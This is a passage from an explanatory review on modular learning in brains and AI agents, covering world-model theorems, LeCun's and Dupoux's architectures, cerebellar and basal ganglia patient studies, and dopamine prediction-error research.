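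This is a good reason to keep knowledge of the world independent of any one goal. However, the agent still has to learn new values or plan again for each goal, so the separation saves less work than it seems to. The world model also helps only if it covers the situations that the new goal involves. An alternative is a goal-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the goal as an additional input. It can serve many goals without any part labeled as a world model, although it may need to contain much of the same knowledge.

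### Splitting a history into choices and responses

The most mathematical argument starts from the probability of a whole history of states and actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, writes it in essentially this form:

P(history) = Π π(aᵢ | hᵢ) × P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

The symbol Π means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. The term π(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the agent chooses action aᵢ given the history so far, and P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) is the probability that the world then moves to state sᵢ₊₁. Suppose the agent makes two choices with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and the world's transitions have probabilities 0.9 and 0.7. The history then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.63, or about 0.25. If the agent instead makes both choices with probability 1, its factor rises from 0.4 to 1, but the world's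 factor is still 0.63.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a learner can fit the policy and the world model separately. When the senses are imperfect, Cifuentes adds another factor, the probability of each observation given the true state. The formula then has separate terms for sensing, choosing and the world's response, which nearly match the three jobs. Perception, however, has to infer the state from the observation, which is the reverse of what the sensing term describes.

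The formula doesn't single out this division, though. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, survey robot systems that combine prediction and action. Some first generate a picture of the desired future and then use an inverse model to find the actions that lead there. With o for future observations and a for actions, the rules of probability allow both orders:

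P(o, a | past) = P(a | past) × P(o | past, a) = P(o | past) × P(a | past, o)

Both are exact. Other systems in the survey generate observations and actions together, without this split. Fitting the terms separately also assumes that the policy and the world model share no connections, though both might benefit from a shared visual code. The data for the policy and the world model aren't independent either, since an agent that never turns left collects no evidence about what happens when it does.

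### LeCun's six modules

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's design for an autonomous agent, which is based on these arguments. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model fills in information the senses don't provide and predicts future states, including those that would result from actions under consideration. The actor proposes sequences of actions, and the cost module computes a single number that represents the agent's discomfort. A fixed part of the cost module measures immediate harms, such as damage or violations of built-in rules, and a trainable part, the critic, predicts future harms. Of the remaining two modules, short-term memory stores states and costs, and the configurator prepares the others for the task.

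To choose an action, the agent imagines a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the resulting states and the cost module evaluates them. Every module is differentiable, meaning that calculus can show how a small change in its input would affect its output. The agent can therefore trace the cost back through the predicted states to each action and adjust the actions to reduce it. It carries out only the first action, then observes the result and plans again. Doya's method follows the slope of value, and this approach extends it to several future steps, with the agent moving down a slope of cost.

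LeCun wanted the world model to learn mostly by watching. In his proposed training method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), encoders turn the current and next segments of a video into codes, and a predictor estimates the later code from the earlier one. An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same code, so training also pushes each code to retain information about its input. An additional variable allows for several possible futures, and training minimizes the information in it.

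The design has recognizable counterparts to the three modules, but their teaching signals differ. The encoders and the predictor learn together from one set of objectives, so nothing in the training separates representation from prediction. The actor can calculate the cost of imagined attempts, so it doesn't have to wait for rewards from real ones. Every module can also pass corrections back to the modules that feed it, so the distinct parts can be trained together.

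Meta AI listed several unsolved problems, including how to train the critic and how to build and train the configurator, the part of LeCun's design that would address Doya's question of what selects the modules.

### A controller that switches between ways of learning

Dupoux and colleagues proposed a more specific answer in March 2026. Their System A learns from observation, and System B learns from action. System M, for meta-control, decides which of them operates, where each gets its input and whether each is learning. The table compares the designs.

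| Job | Three-way proposal | LeCun's design | Systems A, B and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent the input | Cerebral cortex | Perception | System A |
| Predict what follows | Cerebellum | World model | System A |
| Choose actions | Basal ganglia | Actor and cost module | System B |
| Select which parts work together | Unsettled | Configurator | System M |

The proposal therefore has two learning systems instead of Doya's three. It combines representation and prediction because both can learn from sensory data, and puts the main boundary between observing and acting. The boundary is not strict, because System B's actions determine what data System A receives, and System A's codes make System B's search manageable. Neither system can finish learning before the other starts.

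System M monitors a few summary signals and doesn't process images or muscle commands. These signals include prediction error, uncertainty, bodily states such as pain or low energy, and events that inborn detectors pick up, such as a face or a looming object. In response, System M opens and closes connections among System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. When a child finds a new toy puzzling, for example, it might direct the child's attention to someone who knows how to use the toy, and later switch to trial and error. During sleep, it would shut off the senses and muscles while the other parts learned from replayed memories.

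Unlike MOSAIC, System M would also determine whether the agent reacts, plans or uses a stored skill. Because it controls when each part learns, it could prevent imagined outcomes that are worse than expected from training the agent as real ones do, a problem that Doya left open.

Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's rules stay fixed during the agent's life and that a process like evolution finds them. They describe each agent by a set of inherited parameters φ, which specify the starting systems A₀ and B₀ as well as M. Learning then proceeds as

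(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

and after each life an outer process adjusts φ to improve a measure of fitness over that whole life. This partly answers the objection that inherited wiring cannot anticipate a skill that no ancestor had. A rule such as "explore when uncertain" applies to any skill. The cost is that an entire lifetime of learning provides only one data point for the outer process, which might need millions of simulated lives.

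The proposal is a blueprint, and nobody has shown that fixed rules would be enough. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that people acquire new ways of learning at school, but reply that fixed rules could direct learners to attend to teachers or to practice in imagination. Some existing systems do part of System M's job. In a 2017 agent, for example, a controller decided how much to imagine before acting. But that controller was optimized for its tasks, so it is not evidence that fixed rules would be enough. For most current systems, engineers decide what the system learns from and when.

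### What separation can lose

A representation learned without reward may keep useless detail and lose detail the agent needs. Suppose a ball covers 20 pixels of an image and the leaves behind it cover 3,000. If each missing pixel adds about the same error, leaving out the leaves adds 150 times as much reconstruction error as leaving out the ball. A representation with limited capacity, trained to reduce that error, will describe the leaves even if the agent's only task is to catch the ball.

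JEPA is partly a response to this problem, since its encoders can drop details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves. But a predictable detail, such as the turning of a ceiling fan, may rarely matter to a driver, and an unpredictable one, such as a child running into the road, may matter enormously. JEPA's additional variable is meant to preserve such unpredictable possibilities, and the configurator is meant to direct perception toward what the task requires. Both features are sensible, but the configurator reintroduces information about the task into a representation that was supposed to do without it.

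Engineers have long built robots as a chain of perception, state estimation, planning and control, which lets them test or replace each part separately. But errors in one part can spread to others, as Lu and colleagues note. If the perception module misses a glass table, even a perfect planner will send the robot into it. If engineers have frozen the perception module, it can't learn from the collision.

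Prediction has a similar weakness because small errors add up over many steps. A world model that is correct 99% of the time at each step, with independent errors, has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 consecutive steps right. It may also be accurate about the wrong things. Lu and colleagues warn that a robot may not be able to bring about a future that looks plausible. One remedy is to train prediction and action together, although this makes it harder for engineers to check each part separately.

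Rodney Brooks raised a deeper objection in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), arguing that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep sensing and reacting instead of consulting an internal copy. He thought all intelligent behavior could emerge without an explicit model. His objection applies to the division into functions as well as the division into hardware. A catcher who keeps a ball at a constant bearing angle fits his view, and agents trained without a separate world model have since learned a wide range of tasks. It is unclear whether they could do so without acquiring a world model in some other form.

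### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model. Researchers had often cited the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 for a similar claim. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem established only that a successful controller acts deterministically, which is also true of a controller that takes the same action in every state.

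Their own theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities don't change over time, the agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent has a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned or what parts it has.

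A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The main assumption is that for every goal up to that depth

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall below the best agent's, not the reward prediction error. If the best agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

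Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error no larger than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a goal depth of 101 reveals the probability to within about 0.075. At a depth of 1,001, the maximum error falls to 0.024. At that depth, even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one reveals the probability to within 0.071. When δ is small and the goal depth n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

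The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a transition's probability P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can reach 0.0047, almost five times P. A general agent may therefore know little about unlikely transitions.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to recover that number without seeing the door. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left hand and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or raise its right hand and then open it more than k times in ten pushes. The robot closes the door between pushes, and there is no time limit.

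The hand that the robot raises reveals which result it treats as more likely. The researcher repeats the question with larger and larger values of k. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, so the best policy is still to raise the right hand. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so at k = 7 the best policy switches to the left. The switch happens near the middle of the distribution of results, and the estimate is

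P̂ = (7 − ½) / 10 = 0.65

The researcher needs to see only the first move, so the robot never has to push the door. Each attempt adds two subgoals, and the initial signal adds one, so the ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With δ at 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give estimates from 0.55 to 0.75. With more attempts, the range of possible switch points becomes a smaller share of the total. Applying the method to every state, action and outcome recovers the table of transition probabilities, which is a world model.

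The theorem does not apply to agents that consider only the next step. If two levers are equally likely to turn on a light, an agent that always pulls the left one is acting optimally whether both work 90% of the time or 10%, so the probability cannot be inferred from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general for goals that the agent must achieve immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Over several steps the probabilities matter, because the agent has to compare chains of uncertain events.

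### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. However, the agents chose their actions using explicit world models, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover such a model from behavior, not that an agent trained without one would acquire it.

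The theorem also assumes competence at goals that few people would train an agent to pursue, such as betting on how many times a door will open. An agent that does well at many such bets has, almost by definition, learned the probabilities involved, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The result is still informative because the proof needs only a small set of simple goals for each transition, but it doesn't establish that competence at everyday tasks requires the same knowledge.

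Cifuentes extended the theorem in February 2026 to agents that choose at random. This requires δ to be below ½. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two sides of each bet always does at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, an agent has to favor the more likely side whenever the difference is large enough. With m attempts, the error is at most

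√[2P(1 − P)L / m] + 2L / 3m + 1 / m

where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)]. For P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and 50 attempts, this comes to about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. Random choice therefore makes the world model harder to recover but doesn't remove the need for it.

The same bound holds when the agent cannot fully observe its state, even in a world where every state looks the same, because the bets don't require the agent to know where it is. It can wander at random until it has made all its attempts, and only its first move depends on the odds. It might achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead of true states, because an agent in a featureless world then doesn't need the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

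Cifuentes also simplified the questions for deterministic agents. Each goal has only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, and the error falls roughly as (log n)/n. An agent therefore doesn't have to be as general as the original theorem assumed.

Real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others, so it is unrealistic to assume one failure rate for all goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent is not optimal and responds only to its current state and goal, no failure rate below 1 can cover goals of every depth. This is consistent with the original theorem, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. Good performance on those goals guarantees an accurate estimate for that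 part of the world. The world model that a competent agent must contain can therefore be accurate in some parts and wrong in others. For example, an agent that shops online might have an accurate model of logging in and paying but a completely wrong model of pages it never needs.

These results count against Brooks for agents that pursue many long goals, but not for a catcher with one task or an agent that considers only the next step. They don't settle the claim about hardware, because the theorem depends only on an agent's behavior. If an agent with a separate world model and a single network trained on reward behave identically in every situation, the theorem applies equally to both. A general agent must contain the information in a world model, but it can store that information anywhere, including in the connections that produce its actions.

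Richens and colleagues still see a practical reason to build an explicit model. If an agent must learn the information in such a model anyway, its designers may as well train for it directly and make it available for planning. Their theorem guarantees only that an outside observer can extract the information by querying the agent, not that the agent can use it to plan for a new kind of goal.

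## Patients with damage to the cerebellum or basal ganglia

If the cerebellum learns from errors and the basal ganglia learn from reward, then damage to the cerebellum should impair learning from errors but spare learning from reward, and disease of the basal ganglia should do the reverse.

Testing this prediction requires at least two groups of patients. If people with cerebellar damage learn poorly from errors but well from reward, the error task may simply be harder, so that any brain injury would affect it first. Difficulty is a much less likely explanation if patients with damage elsewhere show the opposite pattern. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite results a double dissociation, and it is most convincing when both groups do both tasks in one experiment. Researchers studying learning from errors and rewards have mostly tested one kind of patient at a time, so the case depends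 on combining results from different laboratories and tasks.

The cerebellar patients in these studies usually have either stroke damage or a disease, often inherited, that slowly destroys the cerebellum. The basal ganglia patients have Parkinson's disease or Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that kills cells in the striatum.

### Errors with a direction

In *Intact Ability to Learn Internal Models of Arm Dynamics in Huntington's Disease*, Smith and Shadmehr (2005) compared patients with Huntington's disease and patients with cerebellar damage. They disturbed the patients' reaching movements with sideways forces and measured how an error on one reach affected the command that started the next. The cerebellar patients were profoundly impaired in adapting to the forces. They changed their commands by about as much as healthy people did, but the changes were random and unrelated to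 the preceding error. In terms of the supervised rule, the steps had a normal size but lacked the direction that d − y supplies. The Huntington's patients responded to errors with normal sensitivity and showed no significant deficit in adapting to the forces.

An earlier study by the same researchers found the reverse for corrections made during a reach, which Huntington's disease disrupted and cerebellar degeneration largely spared. Together, the results form a double dissociation between correcting the current movement and correcting the next one. They support the prediction about learning from errors, but because neither study manipulated reward, they leave open whether Huntington's disease impairs learning from reward.

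Gutierrez-Garralda, Moreno-Briseño and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease on human visuomotor learning*, came closer to testing both halves. Patients and healthy people threw balls at a target while looking through a prism that either shifted the view sideways or reversed left and right. *The Functional Role of Striatal Cholinergic Interneurons in Reinforcement Learning* describes sessions of 25 throws before the reversal, 25 during it and 25 afterward.

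Kim, Hamade and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* why ordinary error correction fails with the reversing prism. Suppose a thrower corrects for half of each error. With the shifting prism, a miss of 10 centimeters shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With the reversing prism, a ball that lands 10 centimeters to the right appears to land 10 centimeters to the left. The thrower aims 5 centimeters farther right and misses by 15, then by 22.5. A learner that ignores the direction of the error and repeats the throws that come closest can still improve.

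*The interplay between cerebellum and basal ganglia in motor adaptation* reports that all three groups adapted equally well to the shifting prism, but the basal ganglia patients were profoundly impaired with the reversing prism. Cerebellar patients do have trouble adapting to shifted vision. *Quantitative Evaluation of Human Cerebellum-Dependent Motor Learning through Prism Adaptation* found three patterns of impairment among them in a reaching task that one healthy 51-year-old mastered in 30 to 40 trials.

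The reversing prism tests more than learning from reward, though. A thrower can also succeed by noticing the reversal and deliberately aiming the other way, and has to suppress a lifelong habit in either case, so a problem with strategy or with suppressing habits could produce the same failure. *Learning fast accurate movements requires intact frontostriatal circuits* (2013) lists a conflicting study, in which Huntington's patients learned normally when a display inverted their movements on a drawing tablet. The results may differ because people might be able to correct a pen movement partway, but can't correct a throw after releasing the ball.

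### Parkinson's disease on and off medication

Many Parkinson's patients take drugs that raise dopamine activity, so researchers can test dopamine's effect on learning by comparing patients on and off medication. In 2004 Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly had patients choose between pairs of unfamiliar symbols. In the easiest pair, one symbol was correct 80% of the time and the other 20%. The researchers then put the symbols into new pairs to test whether each person had learned to choose the good symbol or to avoid the bad one. Patients off medication were better at avoiding the bad symbol, and patients on medication were better at choosing the good one.

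The usual explanation involves two types of cells in the striatum, one that promotes actions and one that suppresses them. Kim and colleagues describe how a burst of dopamine strengthens the cortex's connections to the promoting cells, while a dip strengthens its connections to the suppressing cells. A shortage of dopamine would weaken the bursts, and medication could fill in the dips. Parkinson's disease therefore seems to change which outcomes a person learns from most, rather than cause a general loss of reward learning.

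Evidence is mixed on whether basal ganglia disease spares learning from errors. *Effects of Parkinson's disease on visuomotor adaptation* (2003) found that patients adapted more slowly and less fully than healthy people when the relation between movement and vision changed. *Larger, but not better, motor adaptation ability inherent in medicated Parkinson's disease* notes that other studies found normal adaptation, and suggests that some tasks leave more room for conscious strategies. It found that medicated patients adapted more than healthy people when the role of strategy was reduced.

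Some Parkinson's patients adapt normally to a disturbance the first time but don't show the usual savings, which is faster learning when they meet the same disturbance again. *Different mechanisms contributing to savings and anterograde interference are impaired* (Leow, de Rugy and colleagues, 2013) cites a proposal that savings depend partly on reinforcement. If they do, this deficit fits the theory, because it would reflect a loss of reward learning in a task that seems to involve only learning from errors.

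### Success or failure as the only feedback

In *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance*, Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015) tested 12 patients with cerebellar degeneration and 12 healthy people of similar age on a reaching task. They gave the same patients two versions of the task, one with visible errors and one with only success or failure, though one patient did not complete the error version.

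Each person reached toward a target 10 centimeters away, with the arm hidden under a screen. A cursor represented the fingertip, and the computer gradually rotated the cursor's path by up to 15°. At the full rotation, the person had to reach 15° to one side of the target to hit it with the cursor. People made 40 ordinary reaches, then 320 in the learning phase, and finally 100 without feedback, which showed how much of the learning remained.

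In the error version, people saw the cursor throughout the reach, and the rotation grew by 1° every 20 reaches. In the reward version, the cursor was invisible. The target turned green after a success and disappeared after a miss, so people never learned the direction or size of an error. The computer rewarded reaches that went farther in the required direction than the average of the person's last ten, until that average reached 15°. The rotation did not grow on a fixed schedule because a slow learner could then have fallen so far behind that no reach succeeded.

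In the error version, the patients corrected each reach as they made it instead of learning a new starting command, which made their learning look almost complete. Late in training, they still started toward the visible target and curved to one side as they watched the cursor drift. When the cursor disappeared, their reaches returned almost at once to their original direction, while the healthy group at first kept much of what it had learned and lost it gradually.

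In the reward version, the patients learned less than the healthy group on average, and some learned little, but they kept almost all of what they learned after the feedback stopped. This better retention comes partly from the type of learning, since healthy young people in a separate experiment also retained a rotation better after learning it from success and failure. However, the healthy older group at first kept some of what it had learned from errors, while the patients kept almost none, so the patients' loss can't be a general property of error learning.

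This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning depend on at least partly different brain circuits. If both used the same circuits, damage that abolished lasting learning from errors should also have harmed retention after reward. However, patients did learn less from reward, which the simple form of the theory doesn't predict.

### Motor noise and exploration

Therrien and colleagues explained the reduced learning with a model that divides the variation in a person's reaches into two parts. Exploration is variation that the person's brain knows about and can learn from. Motor noise is variation that it can't detect. On trial t, the direction of the reach is

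yₜ = xₜ + eₜ + mₜ

where x is the person's current estimate of the correct direction, e is the exploration on that trial and m is the motor noise. After a success, the person adds the exploration to the estimate:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + eₜ

After a failure, the estimate stays the same. The noise also affects whether a reach succeeds, but the brain has no record of the noise, so the person can't repeat it.

Let σₑ and σₘ be the standard deviations of exploration and motor noise, which measure their typical size. Exploration's share of the total variance is

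ρ = σₑ² / (σₑ² + σₘ²)

If exploration and motor noise both have a standard deviation of 2°, exploration's share of the variance is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. If motor noise rises to 4° and exploration stays at 2°, the share falls to 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2. If a successful reach goes 6° beyond the person's estimate, exploration accounts for an average of 3° of that in the first case and 1.2° in the second, so the person with more motor noise learns less from the same success.

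Learning speed falls less than the share does, because a noisy person's successful reaches also tend to go farther. The table shows the model's results for a simplified case in which any reach beyond the current estimate succeeds. The last column gives the percentage of reaches that would land within 5.7° of the correct direction (the width of the target in the experiment) once the person's estimate is exactly right.

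| Exploration | Motor noise | Share ρ | Average step after a success | Reaches on target after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 2° | 0.5 | 1.1° | 96% |
| 2° | 4° | 0.2 | 0.7° | 80% |
| 4° | 4° | 0.5 | 2.3° | 69% |

A person with more motor noise can restore the share by exploring more, but will then miss more often. Each level of motor noise therefore has a best amount of exploration, as Therrien and colleagues also found in their simulations.

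Therrien and colleagues fitted the model to each person's reaches and found that the patients had more motor noise than the healthy older group but explored about as much. Young people had as little noise as the older group and explored more, which helped them learn. The researchers concluded that cerebellar damage hinders reward learning indirectly, by making movements noisier, and leaves the learning mechanism intact.

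The fit alone can't establish this. Therrien and colleagues point out that nearly the same mathematics describes people who correct for only part of their variation after a success, so a weakened response to reward could look like motor noise in the fitted numbers. But there is separate evidence that the noise was real. The patients' reaches varied more even before the rotation began, and varied most in patients with the worst arm coordination.

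### Adding noise to healthy people's reaches

If motor noise explains the whole deficit, healthy people with equally noisy movements should learn as poorly as the patients. Therrien and colleagues tested this in 2018 by adding artificial deviations to healthy people's reaches. The added noise impaired learning from reward, but even when it approximately matched the patients' noise, the healthy people learned considerably better than the patients (discussed in Vassiliadis, Derosiere and Duque, 2019, *Beyond Motor Noise*).

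One possible reason is that healthy people could still feel where their arm had gone and connect that position to the reward. Cerebellar damage can weaken this sense, although clinical tests found no loss in these patients. Vassiliadis and colleagues think it more likely that the cerebellum contributes directly to reward learning. They cite its connections with the basal ganglia and recordings of reward-related activity in the rodent cerebellum. They also note that healthy people explored more after a failure than after a success, while the patients did not.

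The healthy people averaged 25 years old and the patients 61.5, which complicates the comparison. In the original experiment, healthy older people explored about as little as the patients did, so some of the remaining gap may come from aging. The 2018 result shows that artificial noise doesn't reproduce the patients' deficit, but it doesn't show that cerebellar damage causes the rest of the deficit.

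### Finding a strategy

People can also overcome a rotation by working out that they should aim elsewhere. Tsay, Schuck and Ivry (2022), in *Cerebellar Degeneration Impairs Strategy Discovery but Not Strategy Recall*, tested this ability in 16 cerebellar patients and 16 healthy people of similar age. They rotated the cursor by 60° and showed its final position only after a 0.8-second delay. The delay largely prevents automatic adaptation, so people had to find an aiming strategy to improve.

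Early in the first block of rotated trials, the healthy group had changed its aim by an average of 24.5° and the patients by 6.6°. By the end of the block, the averages were 34.5° and 27.8°, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the rotation returned after a break with normal feedback, both groups recalled their strategies about equally well. The patients were therefore slow to discover a strategy but could remember and use it.

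This counts against the idea that the cerebellum only makes automatic corrections. It fits better with Doya's account of predictive selection, in which the cerebellum predicts the results of candidate actions. Tsay and colleagues suggest that people find a strategy by mentally rotating their planned movement, and that cerebellar damage impairs this simulation. Once people know where to aim, they no longer need to simulate, which would explain why recall was normal.

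Unsteady movements might also make it harder to judge whether a strategy is working. In an earlier study, members of the same laboratory added patient-like noise to healthy people's cursor movements, but this did not reproduce the deficit. Tsay and colleagues caution that living with noisy movements for years may have effects that one session with added noise doesn't.

### Choices that need little movement

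Tasks in which people press a button or pick a card reduce the problem of motor noise. *The Role of the Human Cerebellum for Learning* (Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues, 2024) reviews 11 studies of learning in such tasks, with a total of 131 cerebellar patients.

| Result compared with healthy people or test norms | Studies | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance | 5 | 67 |
| No clear evidence either way | 2 | 16 |
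| No difference | 4 | 48 |

Eight of the studies used versions of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by features such as color or shape and infer from feedback when the rule has changed. The test requires memory, attention and flexible reasoning as well as learning from feedback, so a low score doesn't show which ability is impaired. The two studies limited to patients with degenerative disease used simpler tasks, in which people learned by trial and error which response went with each stimulus. Both found that patients learned more slowly, which is better evidence for a cerebellar role in reward learning than the card-sorting scores.

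*Impaired reinforcement learning and coding of prediction errors in patients* (Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 people with cerebellar degeneration to 25 healthy people. In each trial, a symbol appeared and the person pressed one of two buttons, winning 20 cents or losing 10. For two of the four symbols, the correct button won 90% of the time. For the other two, the outcome was random. Despite the paper's title, the patients chose the correct button about as often as the healthy group did, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.341).

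The difference appeared in electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Berlijn and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model to each person's choices and used it to estimate the reward prediction error on every trial. In healthy people, a more surprising win produced a more positive signal about 200 to 350 milliseconds after the feedback. In the patients, the signal did not vary with the size of the prediction error.

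Cerebellar degeneration altered the brain's response to unexpected reward without measurably reducing accuracy in this task. The affected signal probably comes mainly from the cortex, so the result doesn't show that the cerebellum learns from reward. Perhaps the cerebellum supplies predictions that the cortex uses to evaluate outcomes, and the basal ganglia can learn simple choices without those predictions.

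### From an injury to a learning rule

Brain diseases rarely damage only one structure. In the strategy study, five of the 16 patients had a form of degeneration that often affects regions outside the cerebellum. Tsay and colleagues found no significant difference between these five and the other patients, but the group was too small to rule out a difference. Huntington's disease also damages the cortex and can cause dementia, which could impair performance on a difficult task such as throwing with reversed vision, regardless of how the basal ganglia learn.

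Seven of the 11 studies in the 2024 review tested patients with long-standing lesions, in whom other brain regions may have had time to take over some of the cerebellum's work. Normal performance in these patients therefore doesn't establish that the healthy brain performs the task without the cerebellum. Progressive degeneration leaves less chance of a stable recovery, which might explain why both studies limited to degenerative disease found impairments.

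Researchers also cannot tell from a task score which learning rule is damaged. If Therrien and colleagues had measured only performance during training, they would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which kind of learning the damage affects.

Magnetic stimulation avoids some of these problems because it briefly disturbs a healthy brain. In *Cerebellar Single‐Pulse TMS Differentially Affects Early and Late Error Processing*, Huvermann, Berlijn and colleagues (2025) stimulated 24 healthy young adults as they learned which of two buttons was more likely to win money. Each trial included one pulse, either shortly after a symbol appeared or shortly before the feedback. The coil was over the left side of the cerebellum in one session and, for comparison, over the top of the head in the other.

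The pulses to the cerebellum did not change how accurately people learned, but they did change the scalp signals that distinguish wrong choices from correct ones. Once a person has learned the task, errors normally produce a more negative signal than correct responses within 100 milliseconds of a button press. This difference appeared late in the session with control stimulation but was not significant with cerebellar stimulation. When the cerebellar pulse came soon after the symbol, the difference between errors and correct responses 200 to 400 milliseconds after the press was larger than with control stimulation.

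Huvermann and colleagues suggest that slower, more conscious error processing may have compensated for the disturbed early response. If so, the brain can compensate even for a momentary disturbance. The comparison site is also imperfect, because stimulation there may affect the part of the cortex that produces the early signal, and the two coil positions may feel different. The experiment is evidence that the cerebellum influences how the cortex registers errors during reward learning, but because accuracy didn't change, it doesn't show whether learning which action to choose requires that influence.

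## What teaching signals reach the basal ganglia and the cerebellum

In animals, researchers can record a possible teaching signal directly and then change it. If dopamine and climbing fiber activity play the roles Doya proposed, each must vary as its learning rule requires, and changing it artificially must change what the animal learns.

### Dopamine and unexpected reward

Wolfram Schultz and coworkers supplied the monkey recordings that supported Doya's scheme, from single dopamine neurons they studied in the 1980s and 1990s. When a light reliably came before juice, the neurons' burst of firing gradually moved from the juice to the light. Their firing also dropped below its resting rate when an expected reward did not arrive, as *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes.

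The reward prediction error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, so that future rewards count fully. Before training, every state has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0, or +1. After training, the light has a value of 1. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so the state before it is still worth about 0, and the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0, or +1. The juice now produces 1 + 0 − 1, or 0, and missing juice produces −1. The drop in firing when the juice is missing is especially informative because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment, so a neuron that only responded to juice, or to lights that precede it, would not change its firing.

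Dopamine neurons' responses do not perfectly match a simple reinforcement learning model. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* (2016) compared six versions of a reinforcement learning model with the neurons' responses to cues during learning. To account for those responses, the model needed a learning rate that adapted to recent errors and a novelty term that faded with experience.

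Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an optical fiber can switch them on or off. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and coworkers trained rats to expect sugar after one cue and then added a second cue. Rats normally learn little about the second cue, because they already expect the sugar. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. In 2016 Chun Yun Chang, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and coworkers briefly silenced dopamine neurons at the time of reward, and rats later responded less to the cues, as they would after a disappointing reward.

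Dopamine can therefore drive learning in both directions, but these experiments don't establish that it works by adding value to a cue, as a critic's error should. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, a 2020 report of three experiments, found that activating dopamine neurons in rats gave the preceding cues no value. Instead, the rats associated each cue with the particular event that followed it, even when that event was another worthless cue.

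In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) studied natural dopamine signals in rats during sensory preconditioning. In this procedure, a rat first learns that one neutral cue precedes another, and only later learns that the second cue predicts food. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and reward. Such a signal could help train a world model, a job Doya assigned to the cerebellum.

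### Learning backward from the reward

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and coworkers challenged this view more directly, proposing that dopamine does not signal reward prediction error. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, they argued that a new model of causal learning fits the dopamine recordings better than reward prediction error does. In this model, the animal looks back for the cause of a meaningful event, such as a reward, and dopamine marks the event as one whose cause is worth learning.

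The model, called ANCCR, stores how often a cue came before reward, whereas a standard critic learns how much reward to expect after the cue. The forward prediction still matters for behavior, but the animal calculates it from the backward one using Bayes' rule. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, write this as

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

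The term on the left is the probability that reward follows the cue, and P(cue ← reward) is the probability that the cue preceded a given reward. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sugar arrives 10 times, always after the tone. The backward probability is 1, and the forward probability is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1. If the sugar stops, the forward probability falls to zero and the animal stops responding, but the backward probability doesn't change because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives.

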